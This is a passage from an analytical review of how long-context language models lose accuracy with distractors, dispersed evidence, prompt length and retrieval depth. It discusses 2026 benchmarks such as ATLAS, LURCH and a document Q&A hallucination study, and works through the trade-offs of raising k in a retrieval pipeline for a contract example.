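Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical account of this competition in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Suppose the model scores each passage on how well it fits the question. The evidence's score has a ceiling, while each distractor's score is partly random. If even one distractor scores high enough, it takes so much attention that the evidence loses its influence on the answer.

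Let q be the chance that a single distractor stays below that level. If the distractors are independent, the chance that all N of them stay below it is q multiplied by itself N times, or qᴺ. In that case, the model can at best answer correctly every time. In the remaining cases, it is right only at some base rate a0, for instance by guessing. Putting the two together gives

A(N) ≈ qᴺ · 1 + (1 − qᴺ) · a0 = a0 + (1 − a0)qᴺ.

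Strictly, this is an upper limit on accuracy, because a model can fail for other reasons. With a0 = 0.1 and q = 0.98, it works out as follows:

| Distractors (N) | qᴺ | A(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.668 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.43 |

N counts the distractors that can compete, not tokens. An insurance clause with a large sum in it might have a q of 0.98, while a paragraph about office opening hours might have a q of 0.9999. About 1,000 of the office-hours paragraphs would do as much damage as five of the insurance clauses. This would explain how a model can handle a very long prompt and fail on a much shorter one.

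The formula's independence assumption is doubtful because liability clauses in one contract resemble each other. A model that isn't distracted by the first probably won't be distracted by the second, so the formula probably exaggerates the effect of adding more similar clauses. Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on two small open models. The attention scores didn't follow the bell curve the theory assumes, and with 100 distractors the scores weren't independent either.

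Their test of the formula on GPT-4o is too small to be conclusive. They hid a fact among 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 sentences of a novel, together with several decoys that gave a different value in the same phrasing. GPT-4o got 10 out of 10 right at the shortest length and 8 out of 10 at each of the others. If length made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that none of the six errors occurred at the shortest length. Every error gave a decoy's value, which suggests competition. But the best-fitting curve has an a0 of 0.777, meaning that GPT-4o would still be right 78% of the time after a decoy had won, which makes little sense as a base rate. N in this test also consisted mostly of ordinary prose, which is nearly harmless according to the theory.

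A second test found a much larger effect. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, had to report a secret code from a text with 50 distractors. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five. However, the decoys used the same wording as the evidence and differed only in the number, so nothing in the text identified the right code. Picking a code at random would give accuracies of 50%, 33% and 17%. With 15 trials per setting, the results fit guessing well, so they are weak evidence of how models handle distractors that a careful reader could rule out. When the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", Gemma made no errors.

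The more useful experiment held the prompt at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens and changed the type of distractor. The models answered questions such as which castle belonged to a character from a fantasy series. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were about unrelated objects or about different facts from the same fictional world. When every record had the form "X's castle is Y", Claude got 32 of 36 right and GPT-4.1 got 58 of 60. Giving the wrong characters the same surname as the right one did not lower accuracy further. Over a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, which makes its score less certain, but the results support the idea that content matters at a fixed length. The losses were also modest, given that every record resembled the one with the answer.

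Ghaffari and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the same 100 HotpotQA questions at lengths from 4,000 to 512,000 tokens, always with both supporting paragraphs in the prompt. It answered 66% correctly at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000, 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. The typical number of paragraphs in the prompt rose from 29 at the shortest length to 3,711 at the longest. Even the shortest prompts included the eight distractors that come with each question, and the paragraphs added at longer lengths came from a general pool. If a0 is zero, a fall this small implies a q of about 0.99996 for each added paragraph.

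GPT-4.1 did twice as well here at 32,000 tokens as it did on Dhara and Sheth's 2,048-token HotpotQA prompts. This is another sign that many of those prompts lacked part of the evidence.

### How much evidence, how far apart, how many steps

Distractors are only half of the matter, because questions also differ in what they require from the text. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, put numbers on three such properties. They built a benchmark called LURCH from 6,550 questions in 17 existing sources, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For a context of L tokens, let S be the number of evidence tokens and H the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

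scope = S / L,

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S).

Scope is the share of the context that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 when the evidence forms a single block and 1 when the context begins and ends with evidence. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the one before. Looking up two dates counts as one step because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing them adds a second.

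Suppose clause 12 and the sentence in Schedule 7 of the contract total 250 tokens, with 120,000 tokens between them. Scope is 250 / 150,000, or 0.17%. Dispersion is 120,000 / 149,750, or 0.80. Depth is 2, since the model looks up the cap and the exception and then applies one to the other. The median scope in LURCH is 0.66%, and the median dispersion is 0.39 among questions whose evidence is in more than one place. The liability question therefore needs little evidence, but that evidence is unusually spread out. The dispersion formula uses only the two outermost pieces of evidence, so two clauses at opposite ends of a contract score the same as twenty clauses spread evenly through it.

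Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each property relates to the score, holding the other properties, the source and the language model constant. The table shows the predicted change in score when a property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
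|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

Length mattered more when the evidence was spread out. The same change in length went with a drop of 1.13 points at low dispersion and 2.01 points at high dispersion. The 0.88-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says that performance "degrades sharply" when evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it isn't. A two-point drop is not sharp, and it is less than twice the drop at low dispersion.

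The comparison understates the effect a wide range of lengths could have, because it covers only the middle half of the lengths within each source. No context is shorter than 32,000 tokens, so the comparison also can't detect any loss that begins at shorter lengths. Gaps were also larger for combinations of properties. After adjustment for source and model, questions above the median on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 7.6 points lower than questions above the median on none. Questions with both high dispersion and high depth scored lowest, at 8.0 points below average, but most of them came from a single source, SciTrek, which asks models to count and compare facts across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, they scored 2.3 points below average.

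None of this shows cause and effect, because Qin and colleagues compared different questions instead of varying the context of a single question. Questions with scattered evidence may be harder for other reasons. The length estimate of −1.66 also doesn't measure the effect of padding. It holds scope constant, and scope is evidence divided by length, so doubling the length means doubling the evidence too. Padding a document raises length but lowers scope, and the statistical model links lower scope with higher scores. But Qin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the number of evidence tokens in place of scope, and length was still associated with larger drops when there was more evidence.

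The three properties are also weak predictors of which questions a language model will get wrong. Adding them to a predictive model that already included the source, the language model and the length reduced prediction error by 0.58%. Source alone reduced it by 4.5%, and length alone by 0.6%. A company with contracts therefore has reason to distrust results from other kinds of document, even those that closely match its contracts in length and dispersion.

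### Does it still matter where the evidence is?

For a while, the best-known problem with long prompts was that models' performance depended on where the evidence appeared. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used evidence well at the beginning or end of a prompt and poorly in between. GPT-3.5's performance could drop by more than 20 points when the relevant document was moved to the middle.

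Recent models show much smaller gaps. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the relevant document at five positions among 20 and subtracted each model's worst score from its best. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Random variation would produce a gap even if position had no effect, so the 2.1 points may be mostly noise. Gaps were often larger in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic, for example, was 6.2 points. Accuracy varied less by position when DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Hong and colleagues found no notable effect of position in their planted-sentence test.

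Better models may not be the whole explanation, because the distractors also changed. Li and colleagues filled their prompts with randomly chosen documents, whereas the 2023 experiment used passages that a retriever had ranked highly. Ghaffari and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on 40 questions from the 2023 data. The model answered 52.5% correctly when the evidence came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it came elsewhere. With the evidence first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made no difference. The sample and model are small, but the results suggest that position can still matter when the distractors are passages that a retriever ranks highly.

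*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip in performance on evidence in the middle is clearest when the input fills no more than half of the model's context window. Beyond that, the dip fades and the advantage shifts towards evidence near the end. A 100,000-token prompt could therefore produce different position effects in models with 128,000-token and million-token windows.

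The effect of position may largely cancel out in a working RAG system. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten for over 60% of queries. A poor position weakens both these passages and the evidence, and reordering passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. For a team with a similar pipeline, testing how well the model handles distracting passages is a higher priority than repositioning the evidence.

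## How large is the effect in current models?

Someone choosing a reader for the contract system needs to know how much accuracy a model available in 2026 loses in total on long inputs, whatever the cause. People first measured this with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which Greg Kamradt made popular in 2023. In these tests, a model has to find one random fact hidden in a long text. RULER, from 2024, added harder tasks such as following a chain of facts or finding frequent words, and many models with advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more did poorly at 32,000. The strongest models now do well on many of these tasks. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's tasks on combining information because the best models already scored near the maximum.

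### ATLAS: 26 models, up to a million tokens

ATLAS tests each model on seven kinds of task at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. Most tasks have 100 questions at each length. For each task, Huang and colleagues take the average height of the accuracy–length curve, which is the area under it divided by its width:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) · [s(ℓᵢ) + s(ℓᵢ₊₁)] / 2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀).

Here s(ℓᵢ) is the score at length ℓᵢ, and ℓ₀ and ℓₙ are the shortest and longest lengths. They average the results for three synthetic tasks, such as locating text and tracing links in a graph, and separately for four more realistic ones, such as answering questions and understanding code. A third number comes from two sets of questions on documents that keep their original lengths. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three numbers, which a weak category lowers more than it would lower an ordinary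 average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54.

Each model gets one score for 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and another for the full range. The formula weights each stretch of the curve by its width in tokens, so the longest inputs dominate both scores. A team whose pipeline sends 8,000-token prompts therefore learns almost nothing from either one. Within each task, results at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens carry about 13% of the weight in the shorter range. In the full range, results at 256,000 tokens and above carry 82% of the weight.

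| Model | 8K–128K | 8K–1M | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (reasoning off) | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5 |

The average relative loss across all 26 models was 24.3%. This understates the effect of length, because the total includes the score on the original-length documents, which is the same in both columns. For example, Opus 4.5's total fell by 26%, but its scores on the synthetic and realistic tasks fell by 33% and 35%.

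Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Between 128,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points, while other models dropped suddenly. GLM-4.7 scored 30.1 at 128,000 tokens, 7.0 at 256,000 and 5.8 at a million, so nearly all of its loss came in the first doubling. An even decline from 128,000 to a million tokens would have put the 256,000-token score at about 22. Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. A 150,000-token contract falls within that range, and ATLAS has no measurements between those two lengths.

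Some of these drops may be caused by truncation. When an input is longer than a model's window, the ATLAS software cuts text from the middle until the rest fits, which can remove the evidence the model is supposed to find. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both this truncation and real weakness. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to send a million tokens, but it matters a lot to one that wants to know whether a model is reliable within its own window.

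Losses also varied by task. GPT-5.2 still scored 98.0 over the full range on a task that requires learning to classify from examples in the prompt. On question answering, its score fell from 74.9 over the shorter range to 30.5 over the full range. In ATLAS's question-answering task, the model must pick out the passages relevant to a question and gets no credit for an incomplete set. The liability question is similar because answering it requires both clauses.

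Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, tended to lose less. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models had a relative loss below 25%, while models run without reasoning lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. But the results for the three models tested both ways don't support the idea that reasoning itself protects against length. Kimi K2.5 lost less with reasoning on (27% against 32%), while GLM-5 lost more (31% against 25%), as did Qwen3.5-397B (23% against 20%). Reasoning is still worth using, because it raised the scores of all three at both ranges.

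### Documents built from known facts

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures fabrication, which ATLAS doesn't. In the contract system, fabrication would mean quoting a liability cap that no document contains. The study used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Roig's method reverses the usual order of work by first filling a database with invented entities and facts, then using templates to turn the database into documents without a language model. Since the database records everything that is true in this invented world, a program can mark each answer without a human or another model. The documents are also new, so a model can't have memorized them in training.

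Some questions need one document, and others need the model to count, add or compare across several. The rest have no answer because they ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents or a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model gets wrong.

Roig tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. He skipped the longer inputs for models that didn't support them, so overflow shouldn't explain the losses. He ran each model eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The table gives the best overall accuracy and the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature.

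| Model | Accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K (%) | Fabrication at 32K / 128K / 200K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 / 87.4 / – | 1.2 / 3.2 / – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 / 90.5 / – | 6.4 / 7.4 / – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9 / 87.9 / 82.7 | 7.0 / 8.0 / 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 / 85.8 / 37.7 | 7.0 / 13.8 / 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 / 83.2 / 57.1 | 16.3 / 10.4 / 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 / 38.4 / – | 41.7 / 53.9 / – |
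| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 / 28.6 / – | 47.4 / 28.3 / – |

The median loss of accuracy from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points. Only Llama 3.2 1B didn't get worse, but it is a very small model that answered about a quarter of the questions correctly at either length. Roig attributes its gain to noise. The model's fabrication rate also fell by 19 points, so it may have declined to answer more often, which earns marks on questions that have no answer.

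The GLM models show most clearly why accuracy at shorter lengths shouldn't be extrapolated to longer ones, even for inputs the models officially accept. GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the smallest loss of any model, but lost 26 more by 200,000. GLM 4.6 was among the six most accurate models at both shorter lengths but came last at 200,000, where it fabricated answers to more than two-thirds of the unanswerable questions.

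At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated more than 10% of the time. This may not be a general limit, because four of the five models that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, weren't tested at 200,000. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, rose from 8.0% to 10.3%.

Roig's figures don't fit well with his claim that rising fabrication drives much of the loss of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Fabrication rose by about 3 points in the median model and fell or stayed level in seven of the 26. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26 points of accuracy while its fabrication rate rose by 4. Accuracy seems to have fallen more on questions that combine several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on those questions, and from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document.

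Part of that fall has a cause other than the reader's robustness, because Roig's longer inputs contain more documents, and a question that asks for a count or a total can then require more evidence as well as more reading. The study is a realistic test of how models cope with a larger collection, but it doesn't hold the question and evidence fixed.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent them often. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly and GLM 4.5 Air about 91%, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 3.4% for GLM 4.5 Air. A length test with only answerable questions would rate the two models about equally.

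Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they hit the output limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at 128,000 tokens when the temperature was zero, and on 2% when it was 1.0. Many teams set the temperature to zero for consistent answers, and they would see little sign of the problem if they tested only short prompts.

The main reason for caution about the exact numbers is that the test documents were made from templates. Documents from one template differ mostly in their names and values, so each is a hard negative for the others. That could overstate the losses for a varied collection, though a company's supplier contracts may be nearly as repetitive. The test could also understate the losses, because a template is unlikely to produce cases as difficult as an exception placed 120,000 tokens after the clause it overrides. The eight repeated runs reduce random error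 but don't make the documents more varied.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and the test method is his own. Nobody has replicated the results with a different method. The study includes no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and its experiments date from around Christmas 2025. I would trust the individual rates in the table less than the finding that models differ enormously.

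### Same length, harder task

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder. In the main version, the model receives around 26,000 random strings of letters and has to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In an easier version, it has to find five consecutive strings that match given letter patterns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high.

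| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns, find any match | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Letter patterns, find all matches | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Find all matches, with near-misses added | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Alphabetical run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Run of five, with eight near-misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Run of five, with near-misses beside the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

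In the last two rows, a near-miss is a run of five strings with two neighbours swapped. With eight near-misses scattered through the text, Opus fell from 97% to 1%. When Jain and Velingker put the near-misses next to the correct run, all three models did at least as well as with none, perhaps because the cluster stood out and made the correct run easier to find.

The scores partly reflect a limit on how much models could write, which was 16,000 tokens per question, including their reasoning. Jain and Velingker say that running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the alphabetical run 92% of the time, up from 62%. But its scores on the harder versions stayed well below its score on the basic task at every limit. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 of them into the same number of tokens, its score fell from 92% to 10%.

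Even on the basic task, turning reasoning off lowered Opus's score from 97% to 25% and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 2%. A team that disables reasoning to make its system faster can't rely on scores obtained with reasoning on.

In real documents, near-misses did much less harm. Opus fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%. The collapse to almost zero may therefore be specific to random strings, and people don't need to find alphabetical runs in contracts.

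The comparison between "any" and "all" is closer to legal work. Both versions had exactly one correct match, but asking for all matches means checking the whole text, as does asking whether any clause lifts the liability cap. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, while Gemini fell from 93% to 59%. Opus appears to improve only because it refused to answer some of the easier questions.

### What developers publish

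Developers' long-context scores come from a few tasks. Anthropic lists two in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of links between points and has to trace them. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), it receives a long conversation in which a user has requested many pieces of writing, and has to reproduce one of them. The 8-needle version contains eight very similar requests, so seven of the replies are hard negatives.

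These are the reported scores on the 8-needle version of MRCR v2, in per cent:

| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 25.9 |

The Claude figures come from the technology site All Things How, which took them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. The GPT and Gemini figures are weaker evidence because they come from an AI Insight Log blog post, *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which attributes them to Anthropic, a competitor of both developers. Huang and colleagues independently found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on an 8-needle MRCR task also drops with length, from 85.0 over the range up to 128,000 tokens to 49.7 over the range up to a million.

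Small differences between published scores mean little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports a score of 76% for that model at a million tokens, two points below the later figure. R&D World cautions that Google has moved to the harder 8-needle version of MRCR, so older scores may not be comparable with newer ones.

Opus 4.7 scored 33 points lower than Opus 4.6 at 256,000 tokens and 46 points lower at a million, a drop far too large to dismiss in that way. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was higher, at 87.6% compared with 80.8%. A company that switched to the newer model because it was better in general could have made its long-document system worse.

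None of these figures covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, and the Opus 4.7 result is a good reason not to assume they match or beat their predecessors. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI describes a new way for Codex, its coding tool, to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills up. This helps with long coding sessions, but it is a feature of the software around the model, so it doesn't show how accurately Astra answers from one very long prompt. Among fairly recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash have independent results in LURCH, where the average effect of length was small.

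### Can a published score replace a test?

A published score can rule a model out. If a model collapses at 200,000 tokens on simple template documents, as GLM 4.6 did, there is little reason to give it 200,000 tokens of contracts. Scores can also produce a shortlist without a full ATLAS run, which uses about 1.7 billion tokens per model. Running only the 128,000-token part and the original-length documents uses 14.5% as many tokens and ranks the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). This shorter run can't detect any drop that starts beyond 128,000 tokens.

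Predicting accuracy on a company's own questions is much harder, because doing well on one long-context task is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. In ATLAS, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first of 26 models on the MRCR task but 18th on question answering. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the synthetic tasks overall and 6th on the realistic ones. Across all the models, synthetic scores accounted for only 61% of the variation in realistic scores. A company that chose a model by its MRCR score, the figure developers most readily offer, could have picked Qwen3.6-Plus, which was below average at question answering.

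An MRCR score also doesn't measure how often a model fabricates, because the requested text is always in the conversation. For these reasons, a published score can't replace a test on the company's own contracts, at the prompt lengths and reasoning setting the company will use.

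## How does a retrieval pipeline change what the model reads?

To test a reader model at the prompt lengths it will receive, the company first has to work out what its pipeline sends, which is rarely a whole contract. Retrieval shortens the context, but it also changes which distractors appear and the order of the text, and it can leave out some of the evidence.

The two clauses behind the liability question come to about 250 tokens. A reader also needs the heading and opening paragraph of Schedule 7, which show that the schedule is about data, so call the evidence 400 tokens. If all of it gets through, its share of the context depends on the pipeline:

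| What the reader receives | Context length (tokens) | Share that is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contract | 150,000 | 0.27% |
| Ten chunks of 512 tokens | 5,120 | 7.8% |
| Those chunks expanded to full sections | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| Twelve searches of ten chunks each | 61,440 | 0.65% |

In the third row, the pipeline searches small chunks and gives the reader the full section around each one, which restores headings and definitions. In the last row, the reader is an agent, a language model that chooses its next search. Earlier results stay in its context, so twelve searches add up to 12 × 10 × 512 = 61,440 tokens, not counting instructions and the model's reasoning.

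Every row uses the same question and contract. If a team tests its reader at 5,000 tokens and later turns on other retrieval features, the reader will run at four times the tested length with section expansion, or twelve times with agentic search.

The evidence makes up 8% of the text in the ten chunks, which is 29 times its share of the whole contract. The other 92% is no longer ordinary contract text, so the higher share of evidence doesn't make the chunks 29 times easier to read.

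### Why most retrieved distractors are hard negatives

Splitting the contract into 512-token pieces produces about 293 chunks. The retriever returns the ten that score highest against a question about liability for leaked data, whereas ten chosen at random would mostly cover things like notice periods and office hours. At most two or three of the retrieved chunks contain Clause 12 or the relevant parts of Schedule 7. The rest are distractors, such as the cap on the customer's own liability and the insurance clause, and they are hard negatives by definition because they outscored about 280 other chunks.

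A retrieval pipeline can also add harmless text. If the contract has only five passages about liability, the retriever still returns ten chunks, and the last few may be harmless. Section expansion adds text based on its position in the document, whether or not it resembles the question, so the 20,000-token prompt may contain only a few more hard negatives than the 5,120-token one.

Repantis and colleagues replaced hard negatives with low-ranked passages and found that hard negatives do harm that length can't explain. Better search makes these negatives harder. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three models one passage with the answer and varying numbers of passages without it. The added passages came from two embedding-based retrievers (e5 and Contriever), a keyword-based one (BM25), or random selection. Accuracy generally fell as the number of added passages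 grew. Passages from e5, the best of the three retrievers, did more harm than those from BM25 or random selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not hard negatives, so a length test padded with random text would have missed this weakness.

### When is a larger k worth it?

Raising k makes it more likely that Schedule 7 reaches the reader, but it also adds text that can mislead the reader. Let R be the chance that all the evidence for a question reaches the reader. Then

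accuracy = R × A(evidence present) + (1 − R) × A(evidence absent),

where each A is the reader's accuracy on that group of questions. Chunking, search, reranking and packing can all lower R. "Absent" includes cases where only part of the evidence arrives, such as clause 12 without Schedule 7.

In this invented example, R is 0.80 at the current k, and the reader answers 92% of questions correctly when it has all the evidence. A larger k raises R to 0.92 but lowers that accuracy to 85%. Without all the evidence, the reader answers 5% of questions correctly at either k.

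Current k: 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.746

Larger k: 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.786

The reader got 7 points worse and the system got 4 points better. To find how much worse the reader could get before the change stopped paying, replace 0.85 with an unknown a and set the two totals equal:

0.92a + 0.004 = 0.746, so a = 0.742 / 0.92 ≈ 0.807.

More generally, if R₁ and R₂ are the two values of R, A₁ is the reader's current accuracy with the evidence and A₀ its accuracy without, the break-even point is

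a = [R₁A₁ + (R₂ − R₁)A₀] / R₂.

In this example, the reader can lose about 11 points before the larger k does harm.

The result is sensitive to A₀, and 5% can be far too low for some kinds of question. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues on 50 questions about news articles, the search delivered all the needed facts for 28% of questions at k = 10, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. Even if it got every question in the 28% right, it must have answered at least (0.60 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 44% of the others correctly. Perhaps some facts weren't necessary, or some answers were easy to guess. With 0.44 in place of 0.05, the invented system scores 0.824 at the current k and 0.817 at the larger one, so raising k slightly lowers its score. For the liability question, a low value is more realistic, because a reader with only clause 12 has good reason to answer "twelve months' fees".

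The fall from 0.92 to 0.85 is also ambiguous because the two figures cover different questions. The larger k retrieves the evidence for another 12% of questions, where it was hard to find. Suppose the longer prompt does no harm, and the reader still gets 92% of the original group right. Its average would still drop to 0.85 if it got only 38% of the added questions right. A team can measure the effect of the longer prompt by comparing the two settings only on questions whose evidence is retrieved in both.

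### What happened when researchers raised k

Jin and colleagues gave four models increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. With e5 as the retriever, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, whereas with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell slightly. This may be because e5 finds relevant evidence more often. Its top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25. Once a good retriever has found the evidence, further passages add mostly distractors.

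Accuracy also stayed below the share of questions with a relevant passage in the prompt, which Jin and colleagues attribute to hard negatives. That gap is weak evidence on its own, since a model can answer incorrectly even when the prompt contains only the evidence. Their experiment with added passages is more convincing.

In later papers, the best k depends on the retriever and the documents. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the paper's own retriever worked best with one or two documents, while results with BM25 were still improving at five. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that performance peaked at k = 3 for questions about materials science and k = 5 for questions about adjuvants, though it uses RAG only as a baseline for its own method.

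Muthyam found a similar rise and fall with much shorter prompts. The table averages his results over four chunk sizes, with and without reranking. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

| k | Right paragraph found | Answer in prompt | Exact match | F1 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 341 |
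| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.426 | 470 |

Retrieval kept improving after k = 3, but answers got worse. Muthyam mainly attributes this to the extra text overloading the reader model, but he also mentions truncation, which seems at least as likely. The software cut every input to the reader, a small, old model called FLAN-T5-base, at 512 tokens. The prompt puts the question after the passages, so cutting off the end of an overlong input would remove the question.

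The numbers fit this explanation. Exact match divided by the share of prompts containing the answer is 0.65 at k = 2 and 0.64 at k = 3, then drops to 0.52 and 0.46 as the average input nears the limit. Results for individual settings are also erratic. With 140-token chunks, F1 rose from 0.322 at k = 4 to 0.524 at k = 5, which wouldn't happen if extra text steadily hurt performance. Counting the inputs that exceeded 512 tokens would help test the explanation. Until that is done, the drop is weak evidence about readers with windows hundreds of times larger.

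Banerjee and colleagues ran the most useful newer test, raising k from 4 to 200 on the same 50 questions, with chunks of up to 256 tokens.

| k | Tokens of passages (about) | All evidence retrieved (%) | GPT-5 correct (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct (%) | Gemini 3 Flash correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 6,400 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
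| 50 | 12,800 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 25,600 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 51,200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |

All three models did best with 200 chunks, a context fifty times as long as with four, and their performance had no earlier peak. The search needed a very large k to find every fact, so R was still rising at values of k where it would have levelled off for most of Jin and colleagues' questions.

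Fifty questions is a small sample, but Banerjee and colleagues also tested three open models on 200 questions. When k increased from 10 to 200, GLM-5.2's score rose from 53.0% to 72.5% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 47.5% to 67.5%. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model, gained less (43.5% to 51.0%). When it also had to cite its evidence, it scored 28.5% at both values of k.

Longer prompts may still have made the readers less accurate. At k = 200, GPT-5's accuracy on questions with all their evidence in the prompt could be anywhere from 76% to 87%. At k = 10, it could be almost anything, because the totals don't show which questions GPT-5 got right. To use the formula, a team has to record whether the evidence for each question reached the prompt.

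Banerjee and colleagues also counted how often models answered correctly and cited all the evidence. Scores on this measure fell as k rose from 4 to 200, from 34% to 22% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 12% for Sonnet 4.5. They write that at k = 4 only the 14% of questions with complete evidence could score, but this can't be right, because GPT-5 scored 34%. Models can't cite a fact that the search missed, so the scoring apparently required fewer citations when the search found less. Some of the decline therefore comes from stricter marking at larger k.

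### Chunk boundaries

Muthyam counted an answer as lost in chunking only if it vanished entirely. If the sentence in Schedule 7 ended up in a chunk without its heading, he wouldn't count it as lost, even though it would be nearly impossible to find. His chunks also didn't overlap.

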